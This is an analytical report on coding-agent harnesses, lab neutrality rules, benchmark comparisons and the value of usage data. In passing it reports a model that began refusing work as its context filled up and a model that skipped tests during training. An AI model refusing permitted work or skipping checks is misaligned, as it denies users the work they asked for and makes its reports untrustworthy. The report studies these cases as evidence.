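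The Commission has used this law to order Meta to supply competitors in AI. Meta had shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission told it to restore free access while the investigation continued. The order came in June, about six months after the investigation began, which is fast for competition law but slow for a start-up. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, so an order that took as long would have come more than three months after the planned shutoff.

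### When computing power runs short

Equal treatment is hard to define during a shortage. Suppose a lab can run 100 units of work an hour. Its own coding product needs 80 and outside builders need 60. If the lab serves its own product first, the builders get 20 units, a third of what they need. The draft law would forbid this. If everyone takes the same percentage cut, the lab's product gets 57 units and the builders get 43.

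The lab can manipulate this result. If it offers customers a free month and demand for its product rises to 140 units, an equal cut gives it 70 and leaves the builders with 30. Basing shares on past use would prevent that, but it would hurt new builders that are growing quickly. An auction wouldn't work either, because the lab could outbid everyone for its own capacity and would only be paying itself.

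A better rule might let every product reserve capacity in advance on the same terms, and limit the lab's own product to what it reserved. The lab would have to publish the rule before a shortage began, because it could use a shortage as an excuse to cut off a competitor. Anthropic partly cited capacity when it explained why it cut off Windsurf. Even under this rule, the lab could move chips from serving customers to training its next model. That would hurt its own product too, but the lab would get the new model in return.

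### A dangerous model with few users

Suppose a lab's new model is so good at finding security holes that the lab releases it only to twenty companies that maintain widely used software. Most builders would be left out, and they could complain because the draft law covers which versions of a model customers can use. The law's faulty security exception would not clearly protect the lab.

Such a release should still count as reasonable if the lab applies the same test to itself. It could require builders to check users' identities, monitor sessions and report misuse, and give the model to any builder that does. If ordinary Claude Code customers had the model while a builder with equally good safeguards did not, safety would be a poor explanation for the difference.

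But the lab's own product may actually be safer. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but often can't tell which API requests belong together. A strict safety test could therefore favour Claude Code every time without any bad intent, and small builders might not be able to afford the monitoring. The lab could reduce outside builders' disadvantage by supplying the monitoring tools along with the model.

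A lab also has good reason to test a dangerous model internally before releasing it, but its product team can use the months of testing to adapt its harness to the model. Giving some outside builders confidential early access, as Anthropic's platform team already does with some customers, would shorten this head start.

### A customer owned by a rival lab

Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have required Anthropic to keep supplying Windsurf despite reports that OpenAI might buy it. But a lab that buys a coding product can see the answers a competitor's model gives in it, and could train its own model on them. The draft has no exception for this risk.

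OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner for more than being a competitor. OpenAI said that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel within a limited time after a change of control, and OpenAI planned to withhold new models in the meantime.

A supplier can fairly treat a customer differently because of a past breach, but not because of ownership alone. A regulator could ask whether OpenAI would have cut off an independent builder with the same record. It could also ask whether a smaller step would have worked. For example, SpaceX could have set up an internal firewall to keep the outputs of OpenAI's models from the people who train Grok, with outside audits and a right for OpenAI to cancel after a violation. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it would discover a violation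 only after the damage was done.

Labs' standard terms would need similar scrutiny. Brookings quotes terms from Google and OpenAI that forbid customers to develop competing models with their services. A neutrality rule could leave those terms in place if the labs enforced them equally. Anthropic's terms go further and forbid customers to use its services to "build a competing product or service" without its approval. On a literal reading, that would let Anthropic cut off any coding product that competes with Claude Code, which a neutrality rule is meant to prevent.

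### Equal access without equal performance

Suppose a lab trains its model in a harness that edits files by matching exact text, as in the earlier example. An outside builder buys the same model at the same price and speed, but its harness expects numbered patches, so more of its edits fail. The lab has not discriminated on anything the draft law lists.

The builder could switch to the lab's edit format if it knew the format. A neutrality rule could therefore require labs to publish the tool descriptions and formats they use in training. The EU has imposed a comparable requirement on Apple. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, outside developers can now ask for access to iPhone functions that only Apple's own apps could use before, such as setting off an alarm when the phone is off. If a model was trained to use a tool that runs on the lab's servers, such as a code search,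 the rule could also require the lab to sell access to that tool.

Requiring the model to work equally well in every harness would go too far. The lab would have to train it in all of them or hold it back in its own, and customers would lose much of the benefit of having one company design both parts. A reasonable rule would require only access and disclosure. That would give builders most of what they need if a page of instructions can teach a model a new edit format. But if the model still reverts to the formats it was trained on, builders will stay at a disadvantage even when the lab fully complies.

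## Does a model work best in its maker's own product?

A model can do much better in one harness than in another without doing best in its maker's. The case for integration depends on the narrower claim that Claude models, for example, write better code in Claude Code than in OpenCode or Grok Build because Anthropic makes both the model and the harness. Floyd proposes testing that claim directly by running the same model in its maker's harness and in an independent one. Many experiments instead use small open models and never try the maker's harness, so they show that the harness matters but not whether the maker's is best.

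### Small models depend most on the harness

Changing the harness has the largest effects on models that can barely operate one. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with only 4 billion weights, on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with hidden tests to check each fix. In an elaborate research harness, the model solved 8.3% of them. About 96% of its attempts hit the turn limit, often because the model never submitted its work, which the harness required it to do. Kim and colleagues then wrote a simpler harness that has five tools modelled on Claude Code's and ends an attempt when the model replies without a tool call. With the same weights, the model solved 37.2% in this harness.

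A much larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, solved 66.5% in both harnesses. It could already follow the elaborate procedure, so simplifying the procedure did not raise its score. The harness also affects Qwen3-8B, another small model. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 1.7% of a SWE-bench sample in mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line, and 6.4% in OpenHands, a fuller harness.

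In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with interchangeable parts and tested 176 combinations of parts, models and tasks to see which parts make a difference. A tool for keeping a written plan helped weaker models keep working long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models solved about as many tasks without it, but the plan lowered their cost by cutting redundant checks. Ready-made tools for reading and editing files helped models that were bad at shell commands, while the others managed with the shell alone at lower cost. Condensing the history helped mainly when the model had little room for it.

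If that pattern continues, a good harness should raise a frontier model's success rate less than a small model's. Some studies of larger models still report big gaps between harnesses, and *Pairing Matters* (2026), which crossed six harnesses with three models, concludes that the choice of harness materially affects what a model can do. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) identifies two problems with such results. First, in a comparison where five harnesses spanned 27.4 points, a single harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so the comparison partly measured how well the researchers had connected each harness. Second, ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points, so a 3-point gap between two single runs may be due to chance.

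### The same frontier model in rival harnesses

Liu and Han therefore repeated their runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and compared the effect of switching harness with that of rerunning the same one. On the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did switching to another. Switching models changed 26%.

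Liu and Han's most relevant results are for Claude Opus 5.5, because its maker also makes Claude Code. On the 45 hardest tasks, the model solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han put Claude Code's likely lead on the easier tasks at between 0 and 4 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

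Even a 2-point lead would matter when scores are this high. Opus 5.5 failed 19 of the 391 tasks in Claude Code and 26 or 27 in the other two harnesses, so a customer might see over a quarter fewer failures with Claude Code. But SWE-bench Verified is old and public, so a model may have been trained on some of the fixes. It could then solve those tasks in any harness, which would hide real differences between products.

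*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) reduced that risk by using private code and recent programming-contest problems. It tested Opus 4.8 in both Anthropic's agent software kit and deepagents, a harness that works with any lab's models, and tested GPT-5.5 in both OpenAI's Codex kit and deepagents. Averaged over 80 tasks, Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its maker's harness than in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

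The average for Opus combines opposite results on two kinds of task. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse than the neutral one on 61 tasks from real codebases and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this difference only after seeing the results and asks for a new study to confirm it. If it is confirmed, Anthropic's harness did worse on the kind of work most customers buy a coding agent to do.

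Two smaller tests used the makers' own products. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) had agents solve problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, two deliberately awkward languages. *RefCraft* (2026) had agents build websites from reference images and included GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models. The table gives the results of all four studies.

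| Model | Maker's harness | Other harnesses | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% (Claude Code) | 93.4% (OpenCode), 93.1% (mini-SWE-agent) | 391 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.8% (Anthropic's kit) | 50.0% (deepagents) | 80 private and contest tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% (Codex kit) | 54.4% (deepagents) | The same 80 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.0 points (Codex) | 51.3 (Claude Code), 49.2 (OpenCode) | 32 websites |
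| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% (Claude Code) | 78.1% (OpenCode) | 160 in awkward languages |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% (Codex) | 96.9% (OpenCode) | 160 in awkward languages |

The maker's harness comes first in five of the six rows, beating its nearest competitor by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Any one of these gaps could be luck, but together they make a small advantage for the maker's harness plausible. The rows share tasks and harnesses, though, so they are not independent.

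Other evidence points the other way. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the makers' products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses and found no significant difference. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a very simple METR harness in 50.7% of random resamples of the results. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more complicated harness in only 14.5%. METR adds that it used plain GPT-5, and that the GPT-5-Codex model might have worked much better in Codex. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are both now several generations old.

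Osmani (2026) reports in *Agent Harness Engineering* that Opus 4.6 scored far lower in Claude Code than in a custom harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. He also describes a team that moved its agent from the top 30 to the top 5 on that benchmark by changing only the harness. However, a team can tune a harness to a public benchmark, so these gains may not carry over to customers' work. *DAR* (2026) found that an independent harness, Terminus-KIRA, worked best with frontier models on tasks that apply written rules to a case. In the Endor Labs results mentioned earlier, Cursor's harness also did better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's own.

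A maker's harness seems to add a few points at most, and on some tasks it does worse than an independent one. The gap between a good model and a mediocre one is much larger.

All of these tests leave out the user. METR noticed GPT-5 in Codex finishing its work with an offer to commit the changes to git "if you want", although nobody was there to reply. People who use coding products interrupt the agent, correct it and approve its actions, and the labs design their harnesses for that. Anthropic or OpenAI might have a larger advantage in supervised work, but no public experiment has had developers use the same model in its maker's product and in another company's without telling them which was which.

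The same experiments also help test the suspicion, described earlier, that labs let their harnesses waste tokens. On the 45 hardest tasks, an attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $0.42 in Claude Code and $0.39 in each of the other harnesses, even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Most of that text is the same each time, and labs charge much less for repeated text. Arjmandi found that the neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the lab's own with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5, although missing usage records make the Opus figure very uncertain. Neither result suggests that labs inflate their own customers' bills. But another company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode and solved no detectably larger share of tasks.

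### Edit tools that models learned in training

The mismatch in the earlier example, where a model sends patches to a harness that expects exact text, can happen with real models. OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, and Anthropic trains its models to replace one string of text with another, according to two Cursor engineers, Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*. Either company's models can work with the other's tool, but they use more reasoning tokens and make more mistakes, though Heule and Katz don't say how many more. Cursor avoids these problems by giving each model the kind of tool it trained with.

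Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents*, read the source code of eleven agents, including a copy of Claude Code's that had been circulating since March. They found a wide range of editing methods:

| Harness | How the model changes a file |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Gives the exact old text and the new text |
| Codex | Writes a patch in OpenAI's own format |
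| Gemini CLI | Gives old and new text; if nothing matches, another model call repairs the edit |
| OpenCode | Patches for GPT models, old and new text for the rest |
| Aider | One of 13 formats, chosen to suit the model |
| mini-SWE-agent | Shell commands only |

OpenCode therefore gave Opus 5.5 an edit tool much like Claude Code's, which may help explain why the model did almost as well there. Independent builders can copy a format once they know it. OpenAI documents its patch tool for outside developers and supplies code that interprets the patches, so developers have to write only the part that changes the files. Anthropic also documents a text-editing tool, but Claude Code doesn't follow that format.

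That last observation comes from the programmer Armin Ronacher, whose *Better Models: Worse Tools* (2026) examines a fault in Pi, an open-source coding agent that uses a different edit format. Pi's edit tool accepts a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added made-up fields, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase", and Pi rejected the call. In the calls Ronacher inspected, the replacement was correct. Neither older Claude models nor the OpenAI models he tested made this mistake.

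In one user's session, Opus 4.8 got about 20% of these calls wrong. If each retry had the same chance of failing, the model would need an average of 1.25 calls per edit, and every failed call would stay in its history. But the fault depended heavily on context, and a fresh request to edit a file never triggered it.

Ronacher's best guess is that Anthropic trains its newer models in Claude Code or something very similar. Claude Code's edit tool takes one replacement at a time, plus an optional setting, and the harness silently drops fields it doesn't recognise. GRPO, as described earlier, would then reward the invented fields whenever the attempt passed its tests. Anthropic has not confirmed any of this, but the explanation fits the fact that the invented fields appear in newer models and in places where another product's tool differs from Claude Code's.

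A page of instructions was usually, but not always, enough to teach Opus 4.8 a new edit format. Pi could prevent the remaining errors with an option in Anthropic's API that stops the model from producing fields the tool doesn't allow. This eliminated the errors in Ronacher's tests, but the option works only for tools below a certain complexity. A disclosure rule would help builders more if it covered both the formats a lab's harness uses and the mistakes it tolerates.

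Labs' harnesses can also be a poor fit for other companies' models. *kw-bench* (2026) tested harnesses on a document-based task. Claude Code opened PDFs as page images, on the assumption that the model could read them as well as Claude does. It fed 6.78 million characters of tool output back to the model, compared with 291,000 for OpenCode. The model under test could not call Codex's patch and search tools. Designs like these may well help the labs' own models, so a test of a Chinese model in Claude Code is little evidence of how well Claude Code suits Claude.

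### What a lab can change on release day

Barbaste and colleagues expected labs' own harnesses to have technical features that multi-model products lacked, but this was mostly not the case. Pi, OpenCode and an agent called Hermes all save money on repeated text, adjust how long a model reasons, and change their instructions to suit the model. OpenCode, for example, has nine basic sets of instructions for different model families. Supporting each lab's models took extra work from the developers of these products, but nothing about the models prevented it.

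Control over updates is the only advantage the study calls unique to a lab. Codex regularly downloads a list of models from OpenAI's servers, with each model's instructions, reasoning levels and tool settings. When OpenAI releases a model, it can change how Codex behaves on everyone's computer that day, without users installing a new version. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that tying a harness to one lab is now less about capability and more about "who controls the update loop".

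A builder could also run the same kind of server, but it can't work out the right settings on its own before the model is public. Cursor, while it was independent, had early access to some models and spent weeks adapting its harness to each one. Its engineers found that one model began refusing work as its context filled up, and they reduced the problem by changing the prompt. A builder without early access would have discovered this at the same time as its customers.

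Builders also learn from the labs' code. Codex is open source, and its instructions show what OpenAI thinks each model still needs to be told. The instructions for GPT-5.2 included rules against fixing unrelated bugs and committing changes on its own. Those for GPT-5.6 contain neither rule, which Barbaste and colleagues take as a sign that newer models have learned such norms. Any builder can read the file and shorten its own instructions. But Google replaced its open terminal agent with a closed one this year, so builders who use its models lost a similar source of hints.

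Offering several labs' models does create one difficulty that Claude Code avoids. If a developer switches from a Claude model to a GPT model halfway through a task, the new model inherits a history full of calls to tools it doesn't have. Cursor adds instructions telling the new model not to call those tools. Switching also means paying full price to send the history once, because the discount for repeated text applies only within one model. Heule and Katz recommend staying with one model for a whole conversation, but that gives up part of the benefit of a multi-model product.

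### When model and harness develop together

A home advantage can arise because the lab adapted the harness to the model or trained the model in the harness. Thangarajah and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, isolated the effect of training in open models. Models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points when they moved to another, though they had varied far less between harnesses before that training. This is the clearest evidence that training can tie a model to a harness, and it makes the small differences for Opus and GPT more surprising. Either frontier labs train in more varied conditions or their models are strong enough to cope with a change, but the published tests don't show which.

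A Huawei-led team then showed that an outsider can train a model in a lab's harness. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in three unmodified harnesses. They placed software between the harness and the model to record exactly what passed between them. The model improved on SWE-bench Verified in all three harnesses.

| Harness | Before training | After training |
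|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% |

The model improved most in OpenCode, where it had scored lowest before training, and the gap between the best and worst harness narrowed from 6.8 points to 3.8. Huawei owns neither the model nor Claude Code, but it could do this training because it had the model's weights and a copy of each harness. Claude Code's user terms might forbid competitors from training a model this way, but that would be a restriction Anthropic chose to impose.

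A stronger form of the integration argument is that the model and the product should change together, as Google's did when its product and research teams repaired Antigravity. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 9-billion-weight model in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*. As the model trained, a second AI system read records of the first model's attempts and proposed changes to its tools and automatic reminders. The researchers kept a change only if it raised the pass rate or the share of attempts useful for training, without lowering the other.

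For instance, late in training the model began skipping tests, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. The second system rewrote the tool that prepares a finished fix so that it automatically ran the relevant tests and reported any failures to the model.

A model trained with ordinary GRPO in a fixed harness averaged 35.3% on three benchmarks. Adding written advice on how to approach repairs, which the researchers removed before the final test, raised the average to 38.3%. The tools that emerged in the first half of training raised it to 41.9%, and continuing to revise them in the second half raised it to 44.9%. About two-thirds of the total gain came from changing the harness. Removing the new tools from the finished model lowered its score by up to 7.7 points.

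This is the best experimental support for developing the model and harness together. But customers care about how the finished pair compares with the same trained model in a good independent harness, and the 7.7-point loss came from putting the model back in a very bare one. The model was also small, and small models gain the most from a better harness. Alibaba made the base model, university researchers made the starting harness, and an OpenAI model running in Codex proposed the changes, so one company did not have to make everything.

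### Training in many harnesses

A lab could instead train its model in many harnesses so that it works well anywhere. Le, Cheng and colleagues ran a controlled test of this in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026). They collected 5,543 attempts by Qwen3-8B at 183 tasks in four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then trained two versions of the model on those attempts and tested both on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in the same four harnesses and in a fifth, very simple one that the model had never used.

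The two versions differed in how training compared attempts. Suppose the model tries to fix the double shipping charge four times in OpenHands and succeeds every time, then tries four times in Aider and always fails. If training compares attempts only within each harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If it pools all eight, the mean and standard deviation of the scores are both 0.5, so each OpenHands attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each Aider attempt gets −1. Pooling lets the model learn from the same data, but it may partly train the model to behave as if every harness were OpenHands.

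Neither training method raised scores much. Comparing within harnesses raised the average score in the four familiar harnesses by 0.48 points, and pooling raised it by 0.77, or about four tasks in 500. Even the larger gain could have been due to chance. In the unfamiliar harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, respectively. The score in the best familiar harness was 7.13 points higher than in the worst, about nine times the larger training gain.

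Le and colleagues' experiment is too limited to show that training in many harnesses fails. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than a frontier model, and its average score ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. A model that fails this often has few successes to learn from. They also trained it on a fixed set of old attempts, while most labs have the model make new ones as it improves. Refreshing the data once in a side experiment made no significant difference. Du and colleagues got gains of 6 to 9 points from new attempts by a stronger model, though they did not set out to test it in a harness it had never seen.

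Moonshot AI has used a version of the idea for Kimi K3, a leading model. Le and colleagues report that it varied the configuration of the harness during training, which may mean different settings and tools more than different companies' products. Kimi K3 still scored differently across products in *RefCraft*, with 49.4 in Claude Code and 43.1 in Codex, a wider gap than GPT-6 Astra had between the same two. With only 32 tasks, the gap could be partly chance. Problems with Codex may also have contributed, since *kw-bench* found a model that couldn't use some of Codex's tools. A survey in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) cites more encouraging research, in which post-training that took the harness into account made models more robust when their tools changed.

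A lab that wanted to support outside products has most of what it needs for this kind of training. OpenCode, OpenHands and Pi are free to copy, and the maker of a closed product such as Grok Build could provide a test version under contract. Training in ten harnesses takes computing power that could have gone into training in one, and the resulting model may be slightly less fluent in its maker's tools. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that no set of tools suits every model best. It recommends that harness designers meet each model "where its training left it", a starting point that the lab determines.

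Labs have mixed incentives to make their models work well in other companies' harnesses. Anthropic earns a lot of revenue from its API, so it has good reason to want Claude to work well in them, but it also gains when a developer concludes that Claude works properly only in Claude Code. A regulator could not easily tell whether a lab had neglected other harnesses on purpose or had just trained in the harness it had. If labs published each new model's scores in several outside harnesses, with repeat runs, builders could see whether the gap between those and the lab's own harness was growing.

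Even a perfect set of such scores would not measure one possible benefit of integration. Suppose that practice in Claude Code, and records of how people used it, made Opus 5.5 a better programmer in general. It would then do better in OpenCode too, so every builder that buys Opus would share the benefit, and comparing the two harnesses would not reveal it. To measure the benefit, Anthropic would have to train two versions of a model, one of them without anything learned from Claude Code, and compare both in the same harness.

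## What is usage data worth, and who may train on it?

A company that owns a coding product can record how developers work with its agent, and may be able to use those records to train a better model than competitors who lack them. *The Training Imperative*, an essay on AI start-ups, recommends that a start-up first build on a lab's API, collect data from its users and train small models for particular features, then use its "data moat" to train a main model of its own. The essay's chief example is Cursor, which had billions of records of people and agents at work.

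The strategy works only if the records improve a model in ways competitors can't easily match and enough customers let the company train on them.

### When more data attracts more users

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model a different kind of learning, in which a company uses customers' data to make its product more valuable to them. The better product attracts more customers, who supply more data. Software companies can repeat this cycle quickly because they can improve a product while people are using it.

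The loop can be weak even when a company has a lot of data. As Hagiu and Wright explain in *Is knowledge power?*, a television maker can record everything its customers watch, but people choose a television mainly for its picture and size. Nest, which sold the first smart thermostat, gained no lasting lead from its data because thermostats learn a household's preferences so quickly.

The shape of the learning curve therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that *n* million coding sessions give a product this fraction of all the benefit it could ever get from usage data:

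$$v(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

A market leader with 20 million sessions gets 95% of the benefit, and a competitor with 4 million gets 80%, so five times as much data gives the leader a fairly small advantage. If the benefit were instead proportional to the number of sessions, and the leader still got 95%, the competitor would get only 19%.

Rare problems make large amounts of data more valuable. If a fault turns up once in ten million sessions, the leader has an 86% chance of having recorded it, and the competitor has a 33% chance. Hagiu and Wright give the example of self-driving cars, which people can't use safely without the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. Rare failures will probably come to matter more for coding agents too. A developer who reviews every change can work with an agent that fails one time in five, but a company that lets agents run overnight needs them to handle unusual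 cases as well.

Usage data can also go out of date. A record of an old model's mistakes with a search tool is of little use for training a new model that no longer makes them. A competitor may be able to copy an improvement without the data that produced it, or buy a substitute for that data. Some data improves the product only for the customer who supplied it. An agent that learned one team's coding conventions would be harder for that team to give up, but no more attractive to anyone else.

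Large companies can also lack the right data. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Musk's company) whose software arranged meetings by email. He wasn't worried about Google's store of emails and calendars because it contained no negotiations between a software agent and a human. GitHub's store of code has a similar gap, since a finished project doesn't show how a developer corrected an agent.

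### Composer 2.5 and its borrowed base

Cursor's models are a good test of the strategy because the company started with plenty of users and no frontier model. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's published Kimi K2.5 weights. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports that Composer 2.5, released in May, scored higher than Composer 2 by 11.0 percentage points on CursorBench, 6.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.6 on Terminal-Bench. (Cursor first published a CursorBench score of 61.3% for Composer 2, only slightly below Composer 2.5's 63.2%, so it had apparently made the benchmark harder since then.) Because both models have the same base, the gains came from Cursor's training.

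It's much less clear that the gains came from customers' data. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits more training, harder practice tasks and new methods, and doesn't mention customers' sessions as a cause. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. One kind can be made without customers' data, from any project with good tests. An agent deletes a feature from the project while keeping the rest working. In the online shop example, it might remove the code that calculates shipping. The model in training then has to write that code again, and its reward depends on the deleted feature's tests.

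Cursor also found a way to correct individual mistakes in long attempts. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, recovers, and passes the tests 200 calls later. As the earlier GRPO example showed, training rewards the bad call along with the rest of the attempt. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint might lower the model's probability of making the bad call from 30% to 2%. Cursor then trained the model to move toward 2% without the hint. Real sessions might help Cursor decide which mistakes to correct, but the method works on simulated sessions.

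Computing power is another possible cause. The blog Build Fast with AI describes a Cursor chart in which Cursor's training accounts for 85% of the computing used to make Composer 2.5, and Moonshot's development of the base model accounts for the other 15%.

The result, Composer 2.5, performed nearly as well as the best models of the time and cost far less to use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on the company's index of coding agents, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, both at very high reasoning settings. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer's faster, more expensive version and $4.14 with Opus.

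Composer 2.5's standard price is $0.50 per million tokens sent and $2.50 per million returned, so the shipping fix from the first section would cost about 18 cents, before any discount for repeated text. The same fix would cost $3.50 with Fable 5.1, a later and stronger model. Usage data probably explains little of that difference. Kimi uses only about 3% of its weights for each token, which makes it cheap to run, and Cursor didn't have to pay to train the base model.

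### Grok 4.5 and the trillions of tokens

Grok 4.5, which SpaceX and Cursor released together on 8 July 2026, is the best-known case of a lab training on another company's usage data. SpaceX had the chips Cursor wanted but had only just launched a coding agent, while Cursor already had users. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" about how developers and agents work with code and software tools.

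That's a lot of data, though how much depends on what Cursor counted. In the shipping example, the harness sends 300,000 tokens over 12 calls, but most of them repeat text from earlier calls. Counting repeated text only once leaves perhaps 35,000 tokens, including the replies. At that rate, a trillion tokens without repeats would be about 29 million bug fixes. A popular product could collect that much quickly, but a new start-up couldn't. DeepSeek's harness was handling about 92 trillion tokens a day by early November, so even if nine-tenths of them were repeats, a day's traffic would contain about 9 trillion new ones.

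Elon Musk described an earlier stage of this work in May, in a post that Backlist reproduces. A model called V9-Medium had finished its main training, with "a lot of Cursor data" added in supplementary training. Fine-tuning was under way, and reinforcement learning was due to begin within days. Musk didn't say that this model would become Grok 4.5, although the timing fits. If it did, Grok 4.5 differs from the earlier Grok model in size as well as training data. AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium* (2026) puts V9-Medium at 1.5 trillion weights, three times as many as the Grok model then in use.

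Other changes came at the same time. The companies trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of new Nvidia chips, Engadget reports, and added science problems, research papers and office work to the data. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* quotes SpaceX on how it worked to remove duplicates from its training text and score the text's quality. Cursor also had large groups of agents build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the solution, and the agents built the rest of the environment. Cursor estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

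Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor's data. To measure it, the companies would have to train a second model of the same size, with the same computing power and practice tasks, but with other text in place of the Cursor data. Cursor's launch page doesn't include such a test. According to the page, an old copy of Cursor's own codebase accidentally got into the training data. This gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on CursorBench, the most relevant benchmark, so Cursor left that score out.

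The finished model was good for its price, but not the best available. It cost $2 per million tokens sent and $6 per million returned, so the shipping fix would cost 66 cents. According to Axios' *Scoop*, SpaceX claimed that the model beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not their largest and latest.

SpaceX and Cursor released Grok 4.6 in August and then Grok 4.7, which has a larger base and had a longer run of reinforcement learning than Grok 4.6. In the results that accompany Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the newer model trails Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench, where Cursor's data should help a lot, though it's a point ahead on DeepSWE, another software test:

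| Test | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software) | 46.3% | 51.8% | 41.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long terminal tasks) | 37.6% | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| DeepSWE (software) | 71.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 56.4% | 39.4% |
| Harvey benchmark (legal work) | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |

Grok's clearest leads are in electrical engineering and law, where records of developers at work seem least useful. This is some evidence against the idea that Cursor's data gives SpaceX something no competitor can match. The data could still have value, because Anthropic and OpenAI have usage data of their own and Grok might have done worse at coding without Cursor's.

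The price SpaceX paid for Cursor doesn't measure the data's value either, because it also covered a harness, a research team and a business with billions of dollars in annual revenue. SpaceX had also been training on Cursor's data for months under the partnership before it owned the company.

### Strong models without many customers

Several Chinese labs have built good coding models with much less product data than Anthropic or Cursor has. DeepSeek did so before it had a coding product. The score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual was almost as high as Composer 2's after Cursor's extra training. The Huawei-led team described earlier improved an Alibaba model by training it in copied harnesses.

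These labs did have some usage data, though, because they sell API access and see failed tests and angry replies from other companies' products. Some of their training text may also have come from Claude or GPT models, which would have given them part of the benefit of American labs' usage data indirectly. The benchmarks also favour them, because a lab can teach a model to fix a well-described bug in a public project without having customers. Working out what a developer meant by one vague sentence is harder to practise.

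The best direct evidence that usage data helps comes from GitHub. The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* (2026) reports that, according to GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, training on data from Microsoft employees led users to accept more of Copilot's suggestions. Users can accept suggestions that are wrong, but this is at least a result from using the data. It also suggests that a large company can get useful records from its own staff, which a small builder can't do.

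Synthetic tasks can replace a lot of usage data, but a company still has to decide which tasks to make. Cursor knew from its engineers' sessions that real requests are far shorter than those in public benchmarks. A company with no users might build thousands of difficult tasks that don't resemble anyone's work. It would probably need far fewer sessions to avoid that mistake than to train a model on them. If so, much of the value of usage data comes early, as in the curve where the smaller competitor got 80% of the benefit. Rare failures are an exception, because more sessions keep revealing new ones.

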